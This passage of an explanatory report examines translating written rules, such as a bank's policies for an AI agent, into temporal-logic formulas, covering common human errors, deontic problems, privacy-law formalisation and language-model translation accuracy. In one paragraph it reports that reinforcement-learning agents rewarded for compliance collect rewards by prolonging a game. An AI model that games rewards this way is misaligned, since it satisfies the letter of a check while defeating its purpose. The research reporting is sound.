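The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows are not a ranking. At the symposium, the researchers also gave people only 15 minutes for the survey, though 14 of the 24 finished it later. But every group did worse at writing formulas than at describing them, and a bank's rule author has to write them. The participants generally worked without a checker to show example runs, so their error rates may be higher than those of an author with good tools. The questions also involved much simpler systems than a bank's.

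In the first study, the G ("always") operator was missing or misplaced in 47 of the 285 formulas written by the 57 students and 7 of the 58 written by the researchers. The next most common mistake was leaving out some other part of what the sentence required. Both mistakes usually make a formula too weak, so a check can miss violations of the policy without giving any warning.

Newer data are consistent with this. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,261 answers from about 254 users of an online tutor. Of the answers, 23% were wrong, and confusion about G accounted for 29% of the wrong ones. Danso and colleagues had a language model write security formulas, and the main problem there was also operators with the wrong scope.

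People misunderstood "until" more often when reading formulas than when writing them. In the first study, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud treated U as if it were W. Two of the researchers did the same. Someone who makes this mistake could review CaMeLoT's rule S1 and see nothing wrong with it.

Both experts and students mistranslated "Red is on exactly once." In the later study, 14 people answered with `F(red ∧ X G ¬red)`, some of them for both logics. This formula requires a moment when the red light is on and never on again afterwards, but it allows the light to have been on earlier too. Used as a rule for exactly one refund per conversation, it would accept "refund, refund, goodbye", because no refund follows the second one. Under LTLf it would also reject a conversation that ends with its only refund, because X requires a next position. A correct version is `F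 refund ∧ G(refund → ¬X F refund)`.

Students also mistranslated wording that assumes a finite run. In the later study, they were asked for an LTL formula for "Green is on in the final state". The right answer was that no such formula exists, because LTL describes infinite runs, which have no final state. Six students instead wrote `F G green`, which is correct only under LTLf.

Some wrong answers came from ambiguous English rather than a misunderstanding of the logic. In the first study, 18 of the students' formulas were correct for a reading that the researchers had not intended. For example, the researchers meant "Blue will turn on" to say that the blue light is on now or later, but some students required it to be off first. The researchers reworded some of the questions before the next round, and only one such formula appeared in that round.

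## Which rules resist translation into temporal logic?

Each mistranslation in the last section can be replaced with a correct formula, but some rules have no correct formula, or have one only after someone changes the rule. These include rules about what to do after a breach, rules that grant permission, rules with exceptions elsewhere in the handbook, and standards such as "act in the customer's best interest", which don't specify an event.

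### "You shall" and "you will"

The formula `G ¬transfer` describes runs in which no transfer happens. But "the agent must make no transfers" is a norm, a rule about what ought to happen, and it still applies after the agent breaks it. LTL lacks the operators for "it is obligatory that" and "it is permitted that" found in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may therefore be unsuitable for norms. The argument uses a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three sections:

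1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they may collect personal information.

An organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, realises its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 therefore excuses collecting the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information still breaks section 3. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed with this reading.

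The argument has five steps:

1. A prohibition applies at every moment, so "A is forbidden" becomes `G ¬A`.
2. Permission is the absence of a prohibition, so "A is permitted" becomes `¬G ¬A`, which is equivalent to `F A`.
3. A breach that somebody makes good still counts as legal, so sections 1 and 2 become one formula, which allows collection if destruction follows.
4. A run complies with the act if it satisfies all the formulas.
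5. The organisation's run satisfies all the formulas, although it broke the act.

The table checks the last step. A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information.

| Norm | Formula | Why the run satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| without an order, no A, or B afterwards | `¬C → (G ¬A ∨ F(A ∧ F B))` | destruction follows collection |
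| with an order, A is permitted | `C → F A` | there is no order |
| if A is forbidden, so is D | `G ¬A → G ¬D` | A happens, so `G ¬A` is false |
| if A is permitted, so is D | `F A → F D` | both happen |

The third formula shows the fault most clearly: by breaking the ban on A, the organisation escapes the ban on D.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reject step 2. Permission to do something does not mean that it will happen. Under `C → F A`, anyone with a court order would have to use it. They sort runs with three formulas instead, slightly simplified here:

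- **fully compliant:** `G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))`
- **compliant after making amends:** `F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)`
- **in breach:** `F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))`

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The organisation's run is in breach because D happens without an order. The new formulas also handle repeat offences better. If an organisation collects personal information, destroys it and then collects more, Governatori's formula accepts the run because destruction followed one of the collections, whereas Alechina and colleagues' formulas classify it as a breach.

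Governatori had already conceded that the example defeats one way of writing norms in LTL, not LTL itself. The remaining objection is that an author has to finish the legal reasoning before writing any LTL. This is true of the three formulas here, since somebody first had to work out that section 3 depends on whether there is a court order. Governatori considers this kind of exercise useless, because a system will always pass a check against formulas derived from its own legal runs. He is right about formulas derived that way, but a bank writes its formulas before the agent has produced any runs, so its check can fail.

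### Why "may" is not `EF`

CTL's `EF` ("on some path, eventually") expresses ability rather than permission, though it looks like a better candidate for permission than `F`. Suppose the handbook says, "The agent may refund up to $500 without approval." The formula `EF small_refund` is true if the agent is able to make such a refund. If a bug allows transfers without verification, `EF unverified_transfer` is also true, although the bank forbids them. If the bank has not yet given the agent its refund tool, `EF small_refund` is false, although the agent still has permission.

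No run can violate a permission, since an agent that is allowed to make refunds does nothing wrong by never making one. A permission matters because it limits prohibitions. The bank's refund rule, `G(big_refund → charge_approved)`, doesn't restrict small refunds, so the permission to make them without approval needs no formula of its own. If the handbook also banned all unapproved refunds, the permission would be an exception to the ban, and the author would have to narrow the ban's formula to exclude small refunds.

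The bank's handover rule, "The agent can always hand over to a person", might itself be a permission. Reading "can" as "must be able to" gave the translation `AG EF handover`. If "can" means "may", the rule means that nothing else in the handbook forbids a handover, and a reviewer would check it by looking for a rule that does, such as "no handover while a refund is pending".

### Duties that arise from a breach

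Suppose the bank adds this rule: "Do not disclose a customer's details. If you disclose them, notify the customer." Deontic logicians call the duty to notify a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it takes effect only when somebody has broken another duty. The obvious translation joins two formulas with "and":

`G ¬disclosed ∧ G(disclosed → F notified)`

| Run | `G ¬disclosed` | `G(disclosed → F notified)` | Both |
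|---|---|---|---|
| no disclosure | T | T | T |
| disclose, then notify | F | T | F |
| disclose, never notify | F | F | F |

The combined formula is equivalent to `G ¬disclosed`, so the duty to notify has no effect. If a disclosure happens, `G ¬disclosed` is false, and the combined formula is false whether or not the agent notifies the customer. If no disclosure happens, the notification formula holds vacuously.

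Dropping the ban doesn't help, because `G(disclosed → F notified)` on its own lets the agent disclose anything as long as it notifies the customer. A more literal version, "if disclosure is forbidden and happens anyway, notify", could be written as `(G ¬disclosed ∧ disclosed) → F notified`, but `G ¬disclosed` and `disclosed` cannot both be true at the same position, so every run satisfies this formula. Governatori notes the same fault in a first attempt to formalise the privacy act.

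The bank can solve the problem by keeping the two formulas separate and reporting a verdict on each. Its monitor also has to keep running after a violation of the ban, because the violation triggers the duty to notify. If the rule sets a deadline for notification, the monitor can report a second violation when the deadline passes without notification.

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a similar approach in a deontic logic. To check a duty that arises from a breach, the method tests whether the new duty holds in the states where the agent has just broken the original one.

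### Learning agents and their penalties

The problem has practical effects when developers use formulas to train an agent through reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards and penalties. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, examines whether LTL can represent the norms such an agent should follow.

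One proof shows that no LTL formula can fully represent an obligation. Suppose a formula means "p is obligatory" and is true of exactly the runs that comply. Its negation should then mean "p is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can break a permission, so every run complies with it, and the negation must be true of every run. Both the formula and its negation would then be true of any run that complies with the obligation, which is a contradiction.

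The proof assumes that negating the formula removes the duty, but a checker only needs a formula that separates runs that comply from those that don't. `G(q → p)` does this for "p is obligatory when q". Its negation means that a breach occurs, not that the duty does not exist.

The researchers then turned sets of norms into formulas of this kind for a game in which a merchant crosses a forest to reach a market, collecting wood and ore. One set required the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas, where bandits attack, but to negotiate by giving up its goods if it was in danger anyway. The formula was equivalent to `G ¬at_danger`. Since the merchant could not avoid danger on its way to the market, it could not leave its home area. When the researchers removed the ban and kept only the duty to negotiate, the most profitable path led through both dangerous areas. They worked out these paths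 by hand because the tool for enforcing the formulas was not ready. A supervisor program that used deontic logic to determine the merchant's duties at every step produced the intended behaviour.

Separate formulas solved the problem here too. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives each norm its own LTLf formula for a violation and its own penalty. The merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up its goods during an attack. When it had to pass through one dangerous area, it gave up its goods there and then avoided the other. This worked only because the program could penalise the same violation more than once; otherwise, entering the second area would have added no penalty.

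Rewarding compliance works less well than penalising violations because a conditional rule counts as satisfied whenever its condition does not arise, so an agent can collect rewards by prolonging the game. In an example about a ban on cutting wood, no reward for each step of compliance worked, because it had to exceed 103 points to make a merchant obey but stay below 60 to stop it from lingering among the bandits.

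Developers still have to decide how heavily to penalise each violation, especially when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan) ranks the norms and calculates penalties that enforce the ranking. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) warns that if there is always some risk of breaking the top norm, a strict ranking may lead the agent to ignore every other norm and its own task to reduce that risk slightly.

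### Exceptions and precedence

Exceptions are hard to translate because adding a formula to a set can only rule out more runs. Suppose a bank bans refunds outside office hours, `G(refund → in_hours)`, and later decides that fraud victims may have refunds at any time. Adding a formula can't grant this permission, so the author has to change the old one to `G(refund → (in_hours ∨ fraud_victim))`. An author who translates a handbook one sentence at a time can therefore get every exception wrong.

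Neufeld and colleagues automate this editing in their study of LTL for norms. Their program goes through every combination of atomic propositions, uses a theorem prover to work out which duties apply once all the exceptions are considered, and writes a formula that forbids any combination with an unmet duty. It also handled a case in which one permission depended on another, as in the privacy act. The number of combinations doubles with each added proposition, so 20 propositions give more than a million, but the program has to run only once.

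Legislation puts these ideas to a harder test. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, formalised the parts of two US laws that govern when an organisation may pass on personal information. HIPAA covers health information and GLBA covers financial information. The researchers extended an earlier privacy logic that divides clauses into two kinds:

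- A **permitting norm** says that an organisation may send information *if* some condition holds. For example, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment.
- A **forbidding norm** says that it may do so *only if* some condition holds. For example, disclosing psychotherapy notes requires the patient's authorisation.

A disclosure is lawful if it satisfies at least one permitting norm and all the forbidding norms. With P₁, P₂ and so on for the conditions in the permitting norms and N₁, N₂ and so on for those in the forbidding norms, the whole law has the form:

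`G(send → ((P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ …) ∧ N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ …))`

Forbidding norms therefore take precedence over permitting ones. If a hospital sends psychotherapy notes to another doctor for treatment without authorisation, the disclosure satisfies a permitting norm but is still unlawful. DeYoung and colleagues found that this precedence matched the intent of both laws.

Norms that permit an action have to be translated together into one formula. If an author translated "may disclose for treatment" and "may disclose to report abuse" as `G(send → treatment) ∧ G(send → abuse_report)`, every disclosure would have to serve both purposes.

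Exceptions also work differently in the two kinds of norm. An exception to a forbidding norm adds an alternative with "or", as when the therapist who wrote the notes may use them for treatment without authorisation. An exception to a permitting norm instead adds a condition with "and", as when a hospital may report abuse only if it informs the victim.

Dogwood, the AWS policy language for agents' tool calls, combines rules in the same way. It blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. Amazon's guide to translating written rules into Dogwood includes two rules about refunds by a bank's agent. One permits refunds of up to $2,500 between 9:00 and 17:00. The other forbids refunds above $500 unless a supervisor approved that charge within the last 30 minutes. If the agent requests an approved refund of $800 at 20:00, and no other rule permits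 it, Dogwood blocks the refund because the approval only lifts the second rule's prohibition.

Cross-references can be harder to translate than exceptions. Under GLBA, a company that receives customer information from a bank may pass it to another company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. The definition of a lawful disclosure therefore refers to itself. LTL lacks the *fixed-point operators* that allow such definitions, so DeYoung and colleagues needed a logic that has them.

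Other clauses fit temporal logic well. GLBA lets a bank share certain information only after the customer has had a chance to opt out and has not done so. This could be written as `G(share → (¬opted_out S offered))`. The formula leaves out the requirement that the customer have time to respond, because the clause gives no number of days.

Some clauses depend on what somebody believes. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a death if it suspects a crime. The logic can include a proposition for this suspicion, but a person has to supply its value. DeYoung and colleagues also left out sections that set only abstract goals, such as developing standards to protect customer records. Of the clauses they formalised, they estimated that an organisation could enforce 47 of 84 in HIPAA and 12 of 15 in GLBA with little or no auditing of individual disclosures, though they had only sketched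 the enforcement methods.

### How much of an agent's policy can a program enforce?

The best available figures for AI agents come from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Forty-nine gave the agent no policy, and another 19 set only goals with undefined key terms, such as refusing "unsafe" requests. Only seven stated verifiable requirements.

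The researchers analysed two of the seven in detail: τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars. To cover a third field, they used language models to write a policy for the medical-records assistant in MedAgentBench. They set aside statements that were not requirements on the agent, such as "User's profile contains their email", then judged whether ordinary program code could guarantee each remaining requirement.

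| Policy | Statements examined | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 120 | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | 88 | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 226 | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements, all in the MedAgentBench policy, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, which tracks where data may go. The other 88 needed only simpler methods, mostly checks on a single tool call, along with fixed confirmation steps, response templates and limits on the format of the agent's output.

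More than 5% of the rules may concern the past, because some rules about the past can be checked against stored data. Under one τ²-Bench rule, the agent cannot cancel a trip if the customer has already flown part of it. The airline's database stores this fact, so a check on the cancellation call is enough. In LTL, such a rule has the simple form `G(cancel → ¬flown)`. Similarly, if the bank's transfer tool stored whether the customer had passed the identity check, it could enforce the transfer rule without a temporal formula. Temporal logic is useful when no existing system stores the relevant history.

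The count also leaves out some rules about order. Hong and colleagues classify "follow this procedure" requirements as unenforceable. In their example, an agent booking a flight should get the user's details before the trip details. The precedence pattern fits this rule, but a customer can give both sets of details in conversation, without a tool call to mark either step. They suggest giving each stage to a separate agent, so that the system's design would enforce the order.

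The remaining unenforceable requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, and matters of common sense. One common-sense rule is that the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest a more precise substitute, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The substitute differs from the original in both directions:

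| Conversation | Original rule | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "I want money for the delay", and the agent pays. | allowed | blocked |
| The agent offers compensation unprompted, the customer replies "compensation", and the agent pays. | broken | allowed |

The 74% is a rough guide to what a bank could expect. Hong and colleagues call it a lower bound because they may have overlooked some enforcement methods. But it could also be too high, because they chose τ²-Bench and CAR-bench for having verifiable policies, which most benchmarks lacked. The researchers also made the judgements themselves, and no medical organisation wrote the MedAgentBench policy.

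### Rules that Amazon's translator sets aside

Amazon's guide lists four kinds of rule that its translation service should set aside without attempting a formula. The last column of the table is about whether temporal logic could do more than Dogwood.

| Reason | Example | Could temporal logic help? |
|---|---|---|
| no condition on any action | always act in the customer's best financial interest | no, because there is no event to check |
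| a request to change an action | redact a Social Security number before storing a note | partly: a formula can check that stored notes contain no such number, but other code has to remove it |
| no matching construct in the language | no wire transfers on weekends or bank holidays | yes, if other code supplies the proposition `bank_closed` |
| history beyond one session | at most ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions | yes, with a log that covers every session and a logic that can count |

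The weekend rule and the cross-session limit are therefore hard only for Dogwood. If the bank sets such a rule aside as untranslatable, it should record which tool could not enforce it, since another tool may be able to. The guide also notes that a small change can make a rule enforceable. Dogwood cannot redact a number from a dispute description, but it can refuse to file a dispute whose description contains one.

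### "Act in the customer's best interest"

Like the courtesy rule, this standard cannot be checked from tool events. Checking it requires comparing the agent's recommendation with others it could have made. With a formula such as `G(recommend → best_interest)`, a person or a language model would still have to make that comparison to decide whether `best_interest` is true.

Examples of good and bad behaviour may not settle what a vague standard means either. Hong and colleagues planned to infer explicit policies for 20 benchmarks from the behaviour each one rewarded, but gave up because the expected answers often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales agents, the agent was supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead was qualified, but to answer an almost identical question.

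The bank can still translate narrower rules that serve the standard. For example, `G(loan_sold → O affordability_checked)` requires an affordability check before the agent sells a loan. An agent could obey that rule and still sell a customer an expensive loan when a cheaper one was available. The bank should therefore record the affordability formula as a separate rule and mark the best-interest standard as untranslated, so that somebody remains responsible for judging whether the agent meets it.

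## How accurately do language models translate rules into formulas?

A bank could ask a language model to draft formulas for the rules that a formula can capture. Researchers have reported accuracies from close to zero to 97% for this task. The differences come partly from the models, but also from which sentences were tested, what help the prompt gave and what counted as a correct formula.

### What counts as correct

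Researchers usually compare a model's draft with a reference formula. The strictest comparison is *exact match*, which requires the two to be the same string of symbols. *Syntactic validity* requires only that the draft be a well-formed formula. *Equivalence* requires the draft and the reference to accept the same traces. If they don't, checking *entailment* in each direction shows whether the draft is stronger than the reference, weaker, or neither.

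Suppose the reference for the bank's transfer rule is `¬transfer W verified`, and three models return these drafts:

| Draft | Exact match | Equivalent | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `G(transfer → O verified)` | no | yes | same meaning |
| `¬transfer U verified` | no | no | stronger |
| `F verified → (¬transfer U verified)` | no | no | weaker |

All three drafts are well formed, but none passes exact match, even though the first is a correct translation. Some researchers also report BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts sequences of symbols shared with the reference. The second draft would score higher than the first on BLEU because it differs from the reference by only one letter.

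Scoring translations by exact match can greatly understate a model's accuracy. In *VERIFY*, Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) trained small models on a dataset of more than 200,000 formulas with matching English sentences. Their best model produced a formula equivalent to the reference for 31.5% of the test sentences but an exact match for only 5.4%, so exact match rejected about five in six of its correct formulas.

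A model checker can automatically decide whether a draft formula is equivalent to the reference. The researcher builds a model that contains every possible run by letting each proposition be true or false at every step, then checks the implication between the formulas in each direction. If "reference → draft" holds on every run, the draft is equivalent to the reference or weaker. If "draft → reference" holds on every run, the draft is equivalent or stronger. If both hold, the formulas are equivalent. When an implication fails, the counterexample is a distinguishing trace, a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other.

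A faithful draft can still fail an equivalence check if the reference formula misstates the sentence. The tests below also compare LTL formulas on infinite runs, so they would miss the error in a formula such as `G(refund → X ¬refund)`, which gives the wrong result only when a run ends with a refund.

### The evaluation by Danso and colleagues

The most detailed study of these measures is the one by Danso and colleagues, published in April 2026. Their main test has 447 English sentences with reference formulas, 306 from *Little Tricky Logic*, the study of people's mistakes with LTL, and 141 from textbooks. Every prompt listed the propositions to use. The researchers tried three prompt formats:

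- The **minimal** prompt names the operators and gives the sentence.
- The **detailed** prompt adds a grammar and defines what each operator means. (It also contradicts itself by forbidding past-time operators and then listing them among those allowed.)
- The **Python** prompt contains program code that defines the operators and evaluates formulas on traces. The model has to complete a line of code that builds the formula.

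They used each format without examples, with three examples, and without examples but with one round of self-revision. NuSMV, the predecessor of the checker nuXmv, compared the results with the references.

Most of the models were old by the time the study appeared. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest model in the main test was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Danso and colleagues report that an average of 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference and about half were well formed. The best result they report is 72%, for Claude 3 Sonnet with the Python prompt. None of these figures matches their detailed results, in which 70% to 76% of the formulas were well formed across the three formats and no score was above 64%.

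The 24% figure is probably too low. For Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the detailed results list between 760 and 880 outputs per setting for only 447 sentences. Roughly half of these outputs were unusable, which suggests that a failed batch was counted alongside a good one. The researchers say they excluded unusable outputs from their accuracy figures, but the percentages for these two models are about half what they would be under that rule. The table applies the rule to the reported counts for prompts with three examples.

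| Model | Minimal | Detailed | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 13% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 39% | – |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 53% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43% | 56% | 65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 60% |

The recalculation also weakens the study's most prominent finding, that writing formulas as Python code substantially improves accuracy. Two of the four models in the Python average have results only for that format, and both are strong models, so they raise the average. Of the two models tested with all three formats, Claude Sonnet improved with Python and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

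### Too strong or too weak?

By Danso and colleagues' own definitions, the models' drafts were weaker than the reference formula more often than they were stronger, although they also conclude that the models tend to over-specify, or write formulas that demand too much. The reference entailed the draft in 34.5% of cases, so the draft was equivalent or weaker, and the draft entailed the reference in 31.5%, so it was equivalent or stronger. Subtracting the 24.4% that were equivalent leaves about 10% strictly weaker and 7% strictly stronger.

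The tendency towards weaker formulas is clearer in a later run with Claude 4.5 on a sample of the *Little Tricky Logic* sentences. Without examples in the prompt, 25 of 54 scored formulas were equivalent to the reference, 14 were weaker and 4 were stronger. The other 11 differed from the reference but were neither weaker nor stronger. Weaker formulas are the greater worry for a bank because they miss violations.

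With propositions supplied, Claude 4.5 scored 37.5% to 59.4% on the security requirements, but these scores exclude 24 of the 56 formulas because NuSMV could not compare them with the reference. Counting those 24 as failures lowers the scores to between 21% and 34%. With propositions supplied, Claude 4.5 did better on security requirements than on general sentences with two of the three prompts, although Danso and colleagues describe security requirements as harder. The security sentences came from VERIFY, where a language model had written them from the formulas, so they may not resemble what a security team would write.

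Danso and colleagues also tested 294 sentences about the past, such as "It previously held that if x1 was true then x2 was true before that". They conclude that models handle past-time operators slightly worse than future ones, but in their detailed results all seven models have a higher average on the past-time sentences. This is encouraging for the bank, whose transfer formula looks back in time, but the two sets aren't closely matched, and the past-time sentences may follow their formulas more literally.

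A model can apply the temporal operators correctly and still translate sentences poorly. With the Python prompt and no examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash made no mistakes in judging whether given traces satisfied given formulas. With the same kind of prompt, it translated only 61% of the sentences correctly.

### Why older tests gave scores above 90%

Ma and colleagues tested four translation systems, all using GPT-4o, on older collections of sentences about circuits, robot navigation and office email. The systems scored 89.7% to 96.7% on exact match. On 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, the same four scored 55.4% to 88.4%, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 43.8%.

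The choice of measure doesn't explain the drop. For the spacecraft requirements, Ma and colleagues count a formula as an "exact match" if two experts judged it equivalent to the reference. This is more lenient than matching strings, yet the scores were lower.

The sentences differ much more:

| | Older collections | Spacecraft requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 15.3 | 43.7 |
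| At least two layers of nesting | 9.8% | 63.2% |
| Average number of propositions | 2.1 | 3.7 |

A typical sentence in the older test collections is "If a holds then c is true until b", where nearly every word corresponds to a symbol in the formula. These collections also replace events with placeholders such as `Prop1`, which removes the problem of grounding. Many such tests use only a small number of formula shapes, such as the 43 in VLTL-Bench, the benchmark that separates translation from grounding. A model can get a high exact-match score only when most sentences have one conventional formula.

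GPT-4o found 98.5% of the propositions in the spacecraft requirements, so most of its errors came from combining them into formulas. Unlike the private spacecraft documents, the public collections may also have been in its training data.

### Results from 2026 models

Two newer studies test recent models. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) wanted more variety than a few dozen formula shapes, so they used Spot, a software library for temporal logic, to generate 897 distinct formulas at random and added 578 rewritten versions. They used fixed rules to turn each formula into stiff but literal English, then had three language models each paraphrase the result, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. The prompts kept placeholder names such as `prop_1`.

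The table shows the share of equivalent formulas on this benchmark and on VLTL-Bench:

| Model | New benchmark, no examples | New benchmark, with examples | VLTL-Bench, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 69.1% |

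The scores in the last column are surprisingly low, since earlier systems had scored 95% to 100% on VLTL-Bench with placeholders. One of those systems, NL2TL, was trained on sentences of this kind, while the models in the table had only a general prompt. High scores on that benchmark may therefore reflect familiarity with its style as much as general skill.

Some of the paraphrases were faulty too. The researchers reviewed every sentence that all five models got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. They did not check sentences that at least one model had translated "correctly", so some faulty paraphrases probably remain.

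*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for still newer models. The researchers wanted to build a small translator that runs on a robot, and they tested two large models for comparison. The prompts contained rules, examples and a list of propositions. The last column shows the best of 20 small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, that had no special training for the task.

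| Test | Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| errands for a robot | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 57.5% |
| nested rules about coloured regions | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 38.0% |
| commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 33.7% |

Each large model had only one run, and GPT-6 Astra ran at a low reasoning setting, so small differences between the two models mean little. The differences between the tests are more informative, as both models did much worse on the coloured-region sentences than on the mine rover commands. A mine rover command combines at most three rules from eleven families of patterns, such as "visit", "avoid" and "stay out until". The coloured-region sentences come from formulas with deeper and less common nesting.

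The coloured-region sentences came from work by Bayat and colleagues, who had found that Claude Opus 4.7 translated 48.4% of such robot instructions correctly. Opus 5.5's score of 74.0% suggests rapid progress, but the two studies used different prompts and probably different selections of sentences, so part of the gain may come from differences between the tests.

The bank's rules look more like the rover's commands than like random formulas. So a current model with a good prompt and a list of propositions might translate most of them correctly, provided the handbook is written as plainly as the test sentences.

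### Nesting matters more than length

Bayat and colleagues also measured what makes a sentence hard to translate. Longer sentences were translated correctly less often, but they also usually have more complicated formulas. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how the odds of a correct translation change with one factor while the others stay fixed. The table converts their coefficients into the change in odds when a factor increases by one standard deviation.

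| Factor | Change in the odds of success | Models with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| size of the smallest state machine for the formula | −56% | 4 of 5 |
| number of symbols in the shortest equivalent formula | −35% | 5 of 5 |
| depth of nested temporal operators | −23% | 5 of 5 |
| length of the English sentence | −9% | 1 of 5 |

The state machine in the first row accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula, and its size is a rough measure of how much a monitor must track. Sentence length had little effect of its own, so a long rule with a simple structure should be easier to translate than a short one that nests an "until" inside an "unless". But the benchmark contains only single statements, so this result does not show that a model can translate a long document well.

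### Branching-time logics

Most tests use LTL, which cannot express the bank's handover rule. For CTL, Schön and colleagues mention a translator by Zrelli and colleagues in which a trained classifier picks a specification pattern and a large language model then continues the translation. Aruta and colleagues tested translation into ATL, which extends CTL to express what agents can bring about whatever others do, and into ATL*, which extends ATL. Two experts wrote the dataset of 1,100 sentences and formulas by hand. The best commercial model, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 86%, and a small model trained on the dataset scored 84%.

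These scores are less certain than those from a model checker because another language model judged whether each formula was correct. Aruta and colleagues compared several such judges with human experts. The verdicts of Llama 3.3, an openly available model, matched the experts' most closely. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable judges because they often marked formulas as wrong when they had the right meaning but were written differently from the reference.

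### Typical mistakes

Quansah and colleagues examined 100 wrong formulas from a version of Llama 3 they had trained on VERIFY. The largest group, 41, had an operator with the wrong scope. Another 28 used the wrong temporal operator, most often U instead of W or G instead of F. Missing or invented propositions accounted for 17, 9 did not fit the propositions' definitions, and 5 were malformed. NeuroNL2LTL's errors also came mainly from wrong scope and wrong operators.

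Their example of a scope error is `(G(p → q)) U r` in place of `G(p → (q U r))`. Suppose the bank's rule is "If a card is reported stolen, the account stays frozen until the customer is verified." The correct structure is `G(stolen → (frozen U verified))`, if verification must eventually follow a report. Moving one bracket gives `(G(stolen → frozen)) U verified`, which fails in both directions:

| Run | Correct scope | Wrong scope |
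|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about opening hours and leaves. | accepts | rejects |
| The customer reports a stolen card and the account is frozen. The agent then unfreezes it before verifying the customer. | rejects | accepts |

In the first run, the misplaced U ("until") makes the formula require a verification even when nobody has reported a stolen card. In the second, the formula requires the account to be frozen only at the moment of the report.

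Some published "errors" are less clear. Ma and colleagues discuss a requirement for a navigation system that combines readings from two modules. While it does so, the angle it uses must be their weighted average, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. With shortened names, the two formulas are:

- GPT-4o: `G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)`
- reference: `G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))`

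Ma and colleagues fault GPT-4o for treating the exceptions as extra conditions and leaving out "until". But the reference formula uses a strong until, which requires one of the exceptions to occur eventually, and "unless" does not require that. The formula therefore rejects a run in which the system uses both modules forever and always computes the average, even though that run obeys the requirement.

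Replacing U with W corrects the reference. GPT-4o's formula is still weaker than the corrected one, because its duty ends as soon as `dual` is false, even if neither exception has occurred. If the system can leave dual mode only through one of the two exceptions, the formulas have the same truth value on every run it can produce. It is unclear whether GPT-4o made a mistake until an engineer says whether the system can leave dual mode in some other way.

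### What the tests leave out

These tests start from a sentence or two that somebody has already selected, whereas a bank would start from a handbook. Danso and colleagues say that finding the relevant passages in a long document is a separate task, which they did not test. None of these studies measures whether a model's formula for a rule on page 3 accounts for an exception on page 40 or a definition in an appendix.

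The tests also contain few sentences that a translator should refuse. Ma and colleagues removed requirements that had explicit time limits or no temporal content, because they did not fit LTL. A model can therefore score well without recognising that "act in the customer's best interest" has no formula. Ambiguous sentences usually have only one reference formula, though Aruta and colleagues list two correct formulas for some sentences with two possible readings.

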